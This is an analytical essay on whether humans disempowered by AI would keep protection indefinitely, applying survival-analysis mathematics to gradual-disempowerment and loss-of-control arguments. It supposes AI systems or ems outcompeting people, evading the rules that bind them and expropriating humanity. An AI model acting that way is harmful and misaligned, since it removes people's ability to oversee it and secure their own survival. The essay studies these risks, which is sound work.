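# Constant and declining hazard rates in arguments about the long-run protection of powerless humans

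## The claim that powerless humans will eventually lose protection

If humans lose all power over the economy and the state, their survival will depend on continued good treatment by others, such as AI systems or companies and governments run by AI. According to one argument, this treatment will almost certainly end eventually, because each year brings some chance that it ends, and even a tiny chance adds up over enough years.

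Whether that follows depends on details the short version omits, especially whether the yearly chance of losing protection stays constant or declines over time, and what counts as protection. Here, *protection* means treatment of humans good enough to secure their survival and basic interests, whoever provides it. *Disempowerment* means the condition in which humans can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Disempowered people can still be protected, as a small child can be despite having almost no power.

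### How people could lose power without anyone seizing it

Much of the current debate starts from *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures currently serve human preferences fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thinking, so whoever controls them has to keep people alive and reasonably willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

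Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that even dictators with firm physical control of a country needed their subjects to work and fight, and had to reckon with revolt if they went too far. His commentary endorses the paper and finds its case stronger than its authors claim.

AI could take that support away. Once machines do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, companies that keep humans involved in decisions lose business to those that don't, and ministries and media firms face the same pressure. Deliberate steering then weakens as well. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state funded by taxes on AI profits, which has little reason to care whether its citizens are represented. The pressures also spread from one system to another. Firms that gain by replacing people can spend their gains on shaping law and public opinion, which brings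 them further gains.

The early stages might feel like success. In a scenario from *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, a financial firm's AI trading systems beat human traders, politicians win elections with AI advisers, and rivals hurry to copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AIs and the share price plummets, because the AIs had the better strategy. Officials discover that they do not understand the systems running key services well enough to change them. All of this can happen while each AI does what its operator intends, and the operators can still collectively reach an outcome that none of them would have chosen.

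That last step is contested. If everybody had a loyal and very capable AI adviser, the advisers might spot the trap and negotiate a way around it. In the online discussion of Mowshowitz's essay, one of the paper's authors replied that even fully aligned personal AIs (AIs that faithfully pursue the interests of the person they represent) would not necessarily solve such collective problems. The author gave the example of local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might invent commitment tactics so elaborate that no settlement is possible. The author was unsure which would happen, and saw the open question as whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

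In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the feedback that would slow the process, as people notice what is happening, organise, and fight back. This is a fair objection to any forecast that humans *will* lose power. It is much weaker against the long-run argument, which takes the loss of power as given and concerns what happens afterwards, when the people who would have to organise no longer have the influence to do so.

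### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Humans can lose power in relative or absolute terms. *Relative* disempowerment means becoming weak compared with other actors. If the economy grows a hundredfold while the human share of it falls from 100 percent to 2 percent, humans own twice as much as before but have almost no say in what happens. *Absolute* disempowerment means being unable to secure food, land or safety for themselves, however rich or poor everyone else is.

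Kulveit and colleagues define powerlessness as being unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which is closer to absolute powerlessness. They also describe a further stage, in which "even basic self-preservation and sustenance may become unfeasible". Competition for resources links a small share to that further stage, because keeping humans flourishing takes a substantial amount of the world's resources.

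The slide from a relative to an absolute loss of power might take a long time or never finish. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there could be a long period in which humans have lost power but live in luxury apartments, with little pressure on them to lose more. He expects scarcity to return later. But he conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not collect a small rent forever, and said only that they would be in a very vulnerable position.

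*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that most people already have almost no influence over where humanity is heading, and the median person is reasonably happy anyway. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, similarly argues that a lone individual has never had any leverage against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to fleece lone individuals. Mowshowitz answers that the individual was safe because the system needed people in large numbers. The butcher and the baker each had something that others wanted. If everybody lost that at once, the happiness of powerless people today would no longer be good evidence about how powerless people will fare in the future.

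This answer seems right but limited. The present case shows that individuals without power can be protected within a system that still depends on people generally. It provides little evidence about a system that does not depend on people, though there could still be other reasons to protect them in such a system.

Kulveit and colleagues write that the process "could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence" over the systems society depends on. They call the resulting disempowerment "global and permanent" and infer that it "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", but they give no probability or date for extinction. They also count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in its own right, meaning a disaster that ruins humanity's long-term prospects, even if people survive it. Their conclusion therefore doesn't depend on how long protection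 would last, which may be why they never work that out.

Other writers differ on whether disempowerment must be permanent. 80,000 Hours writes that humans could become disempowered "perhaps permanently", treats extinction as the extreme case, and allows that some versions of disempowerment might look like a utopia under benevolent AI management. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) defines gradual disempowerment as a permanent loss of human agency. This makes permanence part of the definition, but it does not show that any actual loss of agency would be permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, and argue that anyone who predicts one of them must explain why every realistic path to recovery would fail. Handing decisions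 to machines does not show this by itself, since people may keep the right to revise the arrangement.

### Hazard rate, survival probability and absorbing state

Two terms in the long-run argument come from the statistics of how long things last. Suppose a drinking glass in a busy kitchen has a 2 percent chance of breaking in any week that it begins intact. That 2 percent is the *hazard rate*, the chance of failure in a given period, given that no failure has happened yet. The *survival probability* is the chance that the glass has lasted through every week so far. It is 98 percent after one week and about 96 percent after two, and it keeps falling even though the hazard rate stays the same.

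For a glass, being smashed is an *absorbing state*, a state that nothing leaves after entering it. A glass lost behind the sofa may turn up again, so being lost is not an absorbing state. The hazard rate, here the weekly chance of breakage, can also change. If the owner grows fond of the glass and starts keeping it for guests, the rate drops, and a forecast based on its earlier use in a busy kitchen will be far too pessimistic.

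For humans without power, the hazard rate is the chance that protection ends in a given period if it has lasted until then. The survival probability is the chance that protection lasts without a break up to some date. Extinction is an absorbing state, meaning one that can't be left, but poverty under an indifferent regime may or may not be.

(Risk analysts often use "hazard" in another sense, for a source of danger. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for instance, the "hazard" in gradual loss of control is the existence of AIs with general capabilities, and the loss of human autonomy is its consequence. A hazard *rate* is a number, and it can go up or down while the source of danger stays exactly where it was.)

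### The argument in numbered premises

With these terms the reasoning looks like this:

1. Humans are powerless. They cannot enforce their own protection.
2. In every period there is some chance that whoever protects them stops doing so.
3. That chance never falls below some fixed positive level, a *hazard floor*.
4. Once protection ends, it does not come back.
5. The future over which humans would need protection is very long.

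Therefore humans will almost certainly lose protection for good.

Premise 3 is much stronger than premise 2, but they sound so alike that it is easy to accept premise 2 and think one has accepted both. Hardly anyone would say that the chance of losing protection is exactly zero in some future century, so premise 2 is easy to accept. But a chance can stay above zero forever and still keep shrinking. Premise 3 rules that out, which is what allows small risks to compound into near-certainty. Without premise 4, the other premises still make it nearly certain that protection will fail *at some point*, but people might later recover from that failure, which makes the conclusion much less frightening.

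Kulveit and colleagues argue directly for premise 1, as an outcome that current incentives could produce. They also supply most of premise 5, because if the loss of influence is permanent, humans will need somebody's goodwill for as long as they exist.

They suggest premise 2 more than they state it. They argue that institutions would lose a *reason* to look after people, which makes withdrawal easier to imagine but doesn't show how likely it is in any given year. *Give AIs a stake in the future*, a post on the writer Dwarkesh Patel's site, is more concrete about what could be withdrawn. If AIs outcompete humans economically, the whole human stake in the future depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. A share portfolio or a public income is worth something only while the AIs go along with the system that honours it.

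The argument supports premise 4 only for extinction, where the premise is already obvious. Its claim of permanence applies to the loss of influence, not the loss of protection. People who never regain any power might still lose good treatment under one set of rulers and recover it under the next.

Their argument does not use Premise 3. They give no yearly chance of losing protection, no floor and no horizon, so they make no hazard calculation. Instead, they describe a drift in which human interests count for steadily less as the systems around people change. In the glass example, this would be closer to a spreading crack than to a weekly risk of being dropped. If they are right about the drift, protection could end much sooner than a small constant hazard would suggest. But if the drift stops at some tolerable level, their argument gives no reason to expect a constant hazard after that.

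The word "compounding" can mislead in this literature. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), it refers to sensible local decisions to delegate tasks to machines, which accumulate until humanity as a whole can no longer set its own goals. This explains how premise 1 might come true, but not whether small yearly chances add up afterwards.

Mowshowitz comes closest to stating the compounding step. He writes that humans are unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment "for long". He adds that checks and balances among AIs would not save them, because most such systems have "short half-lives" and break under enough pressure or in conditions far from those they developed in. A half-life is the time it takes for the survival probability to fall by half, and if the hazard rate is constant, every further half-life halves it again. The phrase therefore fits the compounding step, but Mowshowitz gives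 no length for the half-life and does not claim that it stays fixed. More importantly, a short half-life means a large hazard rate. Mowshowitz is pessimistic mainly because he thinks competition would push humans out quickly. The long-run argument is supposed to work even for someone who disagrees with him about that and puts the risk at one in a thousand per century.

The same applies to a remark he quotes from the researcher known as davidad, who estimated that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty. Davidad attributed the gap to the difficulty of robotics. On this view, humans would survive in the interval only until robots improved enough, so their extinction would not depend on small risks adding up over centuries.

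*Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI*, an essay on transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society), also comes close to making this argument. It says that whatever group of humans or AIs controls the technology poses a perpetual risk unless the group meets five conditions. The essay therefore has the long horizon and premise 2, that the risk never quite goes away, but it does not claim that the risk stays above a fixed floor.

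None of these writers states the whole argument. The five premises are a reconstruction from claims that different people make for different purposes, and it would be unfair to attribute all five to Kulveit and colleagues or to Mowshowitz. The reconstruction is still useful because it shows which premises someone can reject. For example, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which humans never regain power but survive, because sparing them takes almost none of the AIs' resources and the AIs care about them at least slightly. It adds the condition that the AIs must be competent and coordinated enough to keep their own values from drifting. Someone who holds this view can accept premises 1 and 5 without reservation but denies premise 3, since AIs that succeed in locking in their own goodwill might push the yearly risk below any floor.

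## How a constant small risk adds up to near-certain loss

The compounding step in the long-run argument is a short calculation, and its simplest version assumes that the hazard rate never changes. Call the yearly rate h. Protection lasts through the first year with probability 1 − h. If it does, it lasts through the second year with probability 1 − h again, so it lasts through both with probability (1 − h) × (1 − h). After T years the survival probability is

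S(T) = (1 − h)^T

Repeatedly multiplying by the same number below one drives the result towards zero. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asks what it would take for anything, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation, to last forever. If the yearly chance of survival is constant, the probability of lasting forever is zero unless that chance is exactly 100 percent.

The danger can arise at any time of year, so the formula also needs a continuous-time version. If each year is divided into n equal slices, each with a hazard of h/n, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − h/n)^(nT). As n grows, this approaches exp(−hT), where exp is the exponential function. For small rates, the result is close to that of the yearly formula, (1 − h)^T. At 1 percent a year for a century, the yearly formula gives a 36.6 percent chance of survival and the continuous one gives 36.8 percent.

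The product hT is the *cumulative hazard*, the hazard rate added up over the period. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a tutorial for cancer researchers, suggests reading it as the number of events one would expect by the end of the period if the event could happen repeatedly. With a cumulative hazard of 3, one would expect about three losses of protection if someone restored it immediately after each loss.

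At a constant annual risk h, protection lasts 1/h years on average. This is the sum 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …, in which each term is the probability that protection is still in place when a given year begins. At 0.1 percent a year, the average is 1,000 years. The half-life is shorter, at 693 years, because setting exp(−hT) equal to one half gives T = ln 2 / h, or about 0.693/h. The average is higher because protection lasts very long in a few cases, and only 37 percent of cases survive that long.

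### What a constant rate assumes

A constant hazard rate h makes survival *memoryless*. Protection that has already lasted 5,000 years has the same chance of lasting another century as protection that began today. The chance of lasting s more years after surviving t years is S(t + s)/S(t) = exp(−hs), which does not depend on t. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that the constant-rate curve is the only survival curve with this property.

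Under a constant hazard, good treatment becomes neither safer as it turns into habit and law nor more fragile as people forget the reasons for it, though people commonly expect both of institutions. Clark and colleagues use a constant hazard for healthy people, a rising one for leukaemia patients and a falling one for patients recovering from surgery. In their data on 825 women with ovarian cancer, the risk of death was high in the first year after diagnosis and lower afterwards.

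The constant-rate model has respectable uses over very long periods. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, apply it to natural threats to humanity because it approximates the extinction records of many groups of species well. The philosopher David Thorstad also uses constant risk in the debate over the time of perils. But fossil species are weak evidence about how long AIs would keep treating humans well, and the formula gives no reason to expect the rate to stay constant.

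### How long is the long run?

The table shows the probability that protection lasts without a break, for three constant yearly hazards.

| Yearly hazard | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% | 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Survival in the last column is practically zero. It varies more in the rest of the table, where the same few values recur along the diagonals because survival depends almost entirely on the product hT. Survival is about 90 percent when hT is 0.1, 37 percent at 1, 5 percent at 3, and below 1 percent at 5. The argument therefore has little force until hT reaches about 1, and loss is "near-certain" only when hT is about 3 or more.

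If protection has a one in a thousand chance of failing each century, or roughly one in 100,000 each year, it has a 99 percent chance of lasting the next thousand years. Someone worried about the next thirty generations could reasonably ignore that risk. The cumulative hazard reaches 1 only after 100,000 years and 3 after 300,000, which is about the age of the oldest fossil that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider for modern humans. The chance of protection lasting a million years is about 1 in 22,000, so someone worried about that period should expect it to fail.

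The conclusion therefore needs a specific time horizon, which premise 5 ("very long") does not provide. In *AGI and Lock-in*, a report on how artificial general intelligence might make institutions extremely stable, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) write that life could survive for millions of years on Earth and plausibly for trillions in space. A loss is 95 percent likely within a million years if the yearly hazard averages about three in a million, and within a trillion years if it averages about three in a trillion.

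But a very small risk can be harmless over a finite period. A constant hazard of one in a billion per year would eventually end protection in an endless future, but the probability of this happening within a million years is only about 0.1 percent. A wide range of rates above zero would not make loss nearly certain, and the upper limit of that range depends on how far ahead one looks.

### A floor is enough

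The argument still holds if the hazard rate varies, provided the rate never falls below some fixed positive number. Showing that the rate would vary is therefore not enough to answer it.

Suppose the yearly hazards h₁, h₂, h₃, … never fall below a positive floor e. The probability of surviving T years is (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T). Each factor is at most 1 − e, so the product is at most (1 − e)^T, which goes to zero as T grows. The survival probabilities in the table are therefore upper limits when the hazard varies but stays at or above the floor. For example, if the hazard falls from 5 percent towards 0.01 percent but never below it, protection has at most a 36.8 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

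Eubanks gives an example in which a single common cause puts a floor under the yearly risk of loss. Someone stores data on a hard drive that has a 50 percent chance of failing each year, adds one more drive every year, and replaces any that fail as long as at least one copy survives. If the drives fail independently, the data has about a 29 percent chance of lasting forever, because each added drive makes it less likely that every copy will fail in the same year. But if there is also a constant yearly chance, however small, that something like a giant comet destroys all the copies at once, the data is certain to be lost eventually, no matter how many drives there are.

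Protection spread over many AIs, companies or governments would have the same weakness. If one of them turned against humans, the others might step in, so adding protectors could keep lowering the risk that all of them fail separately. But it would not lower the risk of an event that made them all fail at once, such as a shared flaw in their training or a war involving all of them. Defenders of premise 3 need only one such common cause whose risk stays above some fixed positive level, so their opponents need every common cause to keep getting less likely or disappear.

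In *Reflections on the extinction–explosion dichotomy*, the mathematician Mike Steel (2014) proves a more general result that doesn't require a minimum risk in every year. It requires only that, however long the bad event has failed to happen, the chance that it ever happens afterwards stays above some fixed positive number. This condition can hold even if whole centuries are perfectly safe, for instance if protection is at risk only when one generation of AIs hands power to the next.

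To prove this, let P be the probability that protection is ever lost, p the probability that it has been lost by year n, and e the fixed positive number. If protection has not been lost by year n, the chance of losing it later is at least e, so P is at least p + e(1 − p). As n grows, p approaches P, because any loss must happen by some year. In the limit, P is at least P + e(1 − P), which is possible only if P equals 1. Steel describes the result as a simple version of Murphy's Law, which says that whatever can go wrong eventually will.

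If P is the chance that protection is ever lost and p is the chance that it is lost within n years, then the chance of eventual loss, given that protection has lasted n years, is (P − p)/(1 − p). When P is below 1, this shrinks to zero as n grows, because p approaches P. So it is inconsistent to hold that protection might last forever and that, however long it has lasted, the chance of eventual loss is always at least 1 percent. Anyone who rejects the long-run argument because protection might last forever has to believe that the total risk over all remaining years eventually becomes negligible. A declining yearly hazard may not be enough, depending on how fast it declines.

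### Compounding does not require independence

A common objection is that one can multiply yearly survival probabilities only if the years are independent, like separate throws of a die. Years in political history are not independent. A government that respected property last year is more likely to respect it this year, and a war in one decade affects the next. If multiplication required independence, the calculation would be invalid.

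Multiplying survival probabilities across periods does not require the periods to be independent. Some introductions to the subject suggest that it does, including the tutorial by Clark and colleagues, which justifies the multiplication by assuming that events occur independently. A few lines later it gives the right reason. The chance that a lung-cancer patient stays free of relapse for 45 days equals the chance of getting through the first 36 days multiplied by the chance of getting through the next nine, *given* that the patient got through the first 36. That condition already accounts for any connection between the two periods. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, another medical tutorial, applies the same product rule to a patient's first three days in intensive care without assuming independence.

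Suppose that protection has a 90 percent chance of lasting through its first year and, if it does, a 99 percent chance of lasting through its second. Although the two years are strongly connected, the probability of protection lasting through both is still a product, 0.90 × 0.99, or 89.1 percent. Multiplying 0.90 by 0.90 would give 81 percent, which is too low because it applies the first year's risk to the second year, when the risk has fallen.

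Since a hazard rate is by definition the chance of loss *given survival so far*, multiplying the yearly survival chances is always valid. (Independence does matter in the example of the hard drives, but there it concerns different copies in the same year, which can fail together. It has nothing to do with one year and the next.)

The objection about independence still raises a question about premise 3, but it does not answer it. If past good treatment makes future good treatment more likely, the hazard may fall as protection lasts, possibly below any floor. Connections between years can also make the hazard rise, as when each small breach of an agreement makes the next one easier. The multiplication does not answer the question either, because it works equally well with hazards that fall to zero.

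### Whose years?

A hazard rate also needs a unit of time. One in a thousand per century and one in a thousand per year are very different risks, and the difference is easy to miss if the risk is described only as "a small chance in each period". Changing units doesn't affect the result if the rate and the horizon change together, since hT stays the same. The result is wrong if the rate is per year of one kind and the horizon is in years of another.

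A constant small risk could add up to near-certain loss within a few decades if the society that protects humans runs much faster than they do. The economist Robin Hanson describes an extreme case in *The Age of Em* (2016), which imagines an economy of "ems", human minds copied into computers. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he puts their typical speed at 1,000 times that of humans. In the book, which Finnveden and colleagues quote in a footnote, he warns that the protection of human assets may "only last for as long as the em civilization remains stable". He adds that a typical em may live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, and he finds it hard to promise stability over tens of thousands of such years, which would be only a few decades for humans.

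If the hazard is 0.01 percent per *subjective* year, the lowest rate in the table, and one calendar year contains 1,000 subjective years, the chance of losing protection in a calendar year is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5 percent. The half-life is just under seven calendar years, and the chance of keeping protection for a calendar century is about 0.005 percent. If the hazard were 0.01 percent per calendar year instead, the half-life would be about 6,900 years and the chance of keeping protection for a century would be 99 percent.

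In a review of the book, Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan similarly calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the risk per human year would be around 40 percent. That figure implies roughly 100 em generations in a calendar year. If ems ran at 1,000 times human speed and a generation lasted 25 to 30 subjective years, there would be only 33 to 40 generations a year, and the yearly risk would be 15 to 18 percent, which is still high. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era, which might last only a year or two.

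In a rejoinder to Hanson about *The Age of Em*, Caplan wrote that his argument made humans likely to be wiped out one year into the new era, and asked Hanson to say what was wrong with it. That is slightly too strong, because at his own figure of 40 percent a year, the odds of loss pass one half only after about 16 months. Expropriation also doesn't by itself mean extinction. The assumption of a constant 0.5 percent risk per generation is more doubtful, and Caplan gives no evidence for it. In a separate summary of his objections, Caplan (2016) himself argues that the risk would probably rise as later generations of ems developed an identity and social ties of their own.

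The conversion also assumes that threats to protection speed up along with thought. Plots, negotiations and changes of custom plausibly would. Faster computers would not make an asteroid arrive sooner, and building weapons or factories takes physical work that might speed up by much less than a thousandfold. Finnveden and colleagues argue that social processes and technological progress cause most wars and shifts of power, and that faster thinking would accelerate both. If such events sped up in proportion, people would see a lot of turmoil in a single year, and those who wanted to be safe just for the rest of their own lives might have to make society far more stable than it would otherwise be.

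## How fast a declining risk must fall for protection to last

Protection has some chance of lasting forever if the cumulative hazard over the whole future is finite, and no chance if it is infinite. The total can be infinite even when the yearly risk keeps shrinking towards zero, if it shrinks too slowly.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this criterion to the survival of civilisation, and *Modifying Survival Models To Accommodate Thresholding Behavior* (2022) gives it for any event that can happen only once. Statisticians sometimes call the probability that the event never happens the "cure fraction". *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) uses this term in its review of the evidence on human lifespans.

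In continuous time, a hazard rate of h(t) shrinks the survival probability by a factor of 1 − h(t)dt over a very short time dt, which is practically the same as exp(−h(t)dt). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the survival probability at time T is exp(−H(T)), where H(T) is the cumulative hazard. If H(T) levels off at a finite number H, the survival probability levels off at exp(−H), which is above zero, but if H(T) grows without limit, the survival probability goes to zero.

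Protection has a nonzero chance of lasting forever exactly when the yearly hazards h₁, h₂, h₃, … add up to a finite number and none of them equals 1. A hazard of 1 in any year makes loss certain, however safe the other years are. Since 1 − h is never more than exp(−h), the chance of surviving T years is at most exp(−(h₁ + … + h_T)). If the hazards add up to infinity, this bound goes to zero as T grows.

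If the sum of the yearly hazards is finite, then after some year the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of losing protection after that year is at most the sum of those remaining hazards, so protection that lasts until then has a better than even chance of lasting forever. It also has some chance of lasting until then, because it only has to survive a finite number of years, none of which is certain to end it.

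Steel cites a general version of this result that allows periods of any length. Counting in centuries, or in the subjective years of a faster society, therefore doesn't change whether protection can last forever, though it may change how soon the danger comes. He also gives two examples. If the chance of an accident falls each year by 1 percent of its current value, the accident may never happen. If the yearly chances are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it is certain. (As written, the second example is true for a dull reason, since the first year's chance is already 1. It would still be true if the series began at 1/2.)

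Defenders of the long-run argument can therefore give up premise 3, the hazard floor, and still reach their conclusion if the risk declines slowly enough. *Charting the precipice*, a report on the time of perils by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, quotes the view that the rate of existential catastrophe "approaches zero within a few centuries" if civilisation survives. The rate must approach zero for protection to last forever, but opponents of the argument also need it to fall fast enough.

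### Halving and slower kinds of decline

Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1 percent a year and halves every 50 years. The cumulative hazard over all time is 0.01 × 50 / ln 2, or about 0.72, so the chance that protection lasts forever is exp(−0.72), or about 49 percent. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the first century.

The chance that protection lasts forever depends heavily on how quickly the rate halves. It is 87 percent if the rate halves every 10 years, 24 percent if it halves every 100 years, and less than 0.1 percent if it halves every 500 years. The cumulative hazard is finite in all three cases, so a finite total does not by itself mean that protection is likely to last.

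Eubanks calls a sequence of yearly survival chances "survivable" if it leaves some chance of lasting forever. He measures the danger in such a sequence in "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's risk that would be as dangerous as the infinite future. In his main example, the chance of surviving year t is p raised to the power b^(t−1), where p is the first year's survival chance and b is a number below 1. The exponents 1, b, b², … add up to 1/(1 − b), which is the number of years at risk. With b = 0.6, surviving forever is as likely as surviving two and a half years at the initial risk. A hazard that starts at 1 percent and halves every 50 years comes to about 72 years at risk, roughly one human lifetime.

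Now suppose instead that the hazard in year t is 1/(100 + t). This also starts at about 1 percent. It falls to half a percent after a century and to less than a tenth of a percent after a thousand years. The chance of getting through year t is (99 + t)/(100 + t), so the chance of getting through T years is

(100/101) × (101/102) × (102/103) × … × (99 + T)/(100 + T)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so the chance that protection lasts T years is 100/(100 + T). This chance is 50 percent for 100 years, 9 percent for 1,000, and about 1 in 10,000 for a million. It approaches zero even though the yearly risk does too.

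The probability that protection lasts until year T halves each time 100 + T doubles. It halves by year 100, again by year 300, and again by year 700. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before, but the halvings never stop, so the probability approaches zero.

Eubanks advises anyone who wants to avoid a car accident to be "a bit more careful (or drive less) each day". A driver whose risk of crashing in year t was 1/(100 + t) would be following that advice, but would still be certain to crash if they drove forever.

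If the decline has the same shape, starting from a lower risk delays the loss but does not prevent it. *Models for species evolution with random deaths* (2026) contains a proof of this kind. In the model, the population grows by at most one member per step, and in some steps a randomly chosen living member dies. As the population grows, each member becomes less likely to be chosen, but the chance that a given species dies out in step n never falls below some constant divided by n. Every species therefore dies out eventually, however small the constant is.

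Protection can last forever if the hazard falls slightly faster than 1/t. Let the hazard in year t be 0.01/t^(1+e), where e is positive. Each doubling of t adds less danger than the one before, by a factor of about 2^e, so the total is finite. With e = 1, protection has a 98 percent chance of lasting forever. The chance is 90 percent with e = 0.1, 37 percent with e = 0.01, and below 0.01 percent with e = 0.001. At e = 0 it is zero. Eubanks shows that sequences like these have at least 1/e years at risk, so a sequence can have arbitrarily many such years and still be survivable.

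A risk may also depend on two trends that pull in opposite directions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology becomes more dangerous in proportion to (1 + t)^k while independent safety measures reduce the danger in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². The hazard is then (1 + t)^(k−2). If k is 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of lasting forever is about 14 percent. If k is 1.5, the yearly hazard still falls to zero, but the total is infinite. Faster growth in the dangerous technology has turned a possible survival into a certain loss, with no change in the safety measures. (They go on to model richer societies that spend more on safety, which can speed up the decline.)

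The risk to powerless humans might rise as AIs get better at evading the rules that bind them, and fall as those rules improve. Evidence that the rules were improving would do little to show whether the risk was falling without evidence about the AIs' ability to evade them.

### Forever and a very long time

The criterion concerns whether protection lasts forever. Survival over a finite period depends on the cumulative hazard up to the end of that period, and a risk that does badly by one standard can do well by the other. The table gives survival probabilities for five kinds of decline.

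| Yearly hazard | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1,000,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, halving every 50 years | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| The same, but never below one in a million | 49% | 48% | 18% | 0 |
| 1/(100 + t) | 9% | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.01/t^1.1 | 95% | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| 0.01/t | 93% | 91% | 87% | 0 |

With a hazard of 0.01/t, protection is certain to end eventually, but it has an 87 percent chance of lasting a million years and a 75 percent chance of lasting a trillion. For periods of that length, this hazard is preferable to one that starts at 1 percent and halves every 50 years, even though the halving hazard gives protection a real chance of lasting forever.

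The probability that protection lasts forever can also depend on differences in hazard that no historical record would be long enough to reveal. Hazards of 0.01/t and 0.01/t^1.01 both give a survival probability of about 87 percent after a million years, but over infinite time the first gives zero and the second 37 percent.

Danger may come from separate events rather than continuously. Anders Sandberg's blog post *Survivorship curves and existential risk* distinguishes ongoing "state risks" from one-off "transition risks", each of which cuts the survival probability by some factor. Suppose protection has a 1 percent chance of failing each time one generation of AIs hands power to the next, and the handovers happen in years 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Only seven handovers happen in the first million years, and protection has a 93 percent chance of surviving them all. But if the handovers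 continue forever without getting safer, protection is certain to fail eventually.

Perhaps nothing physical can last forever. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) point out in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that the universe might eventually be unable to support life or even matter stable enough to store information. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that institutions could pursue fixed values for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". Such a claim requires a small cumulative hazard up to a stated date, not a finite total over eternity.

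### A decline that stops at one in a million

A risk that falls steeply at first may not keep falling forever. Suppose it starts at 1 percent a year, halves every 50 years, and stops falling when it reaches one in a million a year, after about 660 years. Protection has a 49 percent chance of lasting that long. The remaining risk makes loss certain eventually, but it has little effect for a long time. Compared with a risk that never stops falling, it lowers the probability of survival by less than half a percentage point over the first 10,000 years, and from 49 to 44 percent over the first 100,000.

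A floor of one in a million per year takes about 720,000 years to add as much cumulative hazard as the whole early decline. The survival probability is 18 percent at a million years, 2.4 percent at three million, and about 1 in 45,000 at ten million. Survival over the next few thousand years therefore depends mostly on the early decline, while the difference between a floor of one in a million and zero becomes important over hundreds of thousands of years.

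In the online discussion *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a critic objects to a model in which yearly extinction risk settles at one in 10,000 after a time of perils. At that rate, a civilisation has practically no chance of lasting another million years, and the critic finds it implausible that this would still be true of one that had already lasted two million. The reply is that the same rate gives a 99 percent chance of surviving each century, which doesn't look especially gloomy.

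Both calculations are right. The objection shows that a constant floor is a strong assumption over such long periods, and that it needs a reason. But it doesn't show that no such reason exists. A long record of survival would be good evidence against a floor as high as one in 10,000, and much weaker evidence against a floor of one in a billion. (Uncertainty about a constant rate can also make the risk appear to decline as survival continues, even if no underlying danger is shrinking.)

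### How more protectors could lower the risk

Adding protectors can make the hazard fall quickly, because humans then lose protection only if all of them fail together. In Eubanks's hard drive example, with one more drive each year and independent failures, the chance of losing every copy is 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third. Over all years, these hazards add up to 1.

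The survival probability is 50 percent after one year, 37.5 percent after two, 33 percent after three and 30 percent after five, and it levels off at 28.9 percent. The total risk over an infinite future equals that of 1.79 years with a single drive. Nearly all the risk comes while there are few copies, so an owner who started with five drives and added one a year would have a 94 percent chance of keeping the data forever.

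Adding even one copy a year is more than is necessary. Sandberg and Armstrong show that a fixed number of copies with a constant risk of failure will eventually all be lost in the same period, but that the number needs to grow only as fast as the logarithm of time to leave a chance that this never happens. If each copy has a 50 percent chance of failing in a year, keeping log₂ t copies in year t makes the chance of losing all of them 1/t, which falls slightly too slowly. Using 1.9 as the base of the logarithm makes the hazard fall roughly as 1/t^1.08, which is fast enough. By year one million, the first schedule requires about 20 copies and the second only one or two more.

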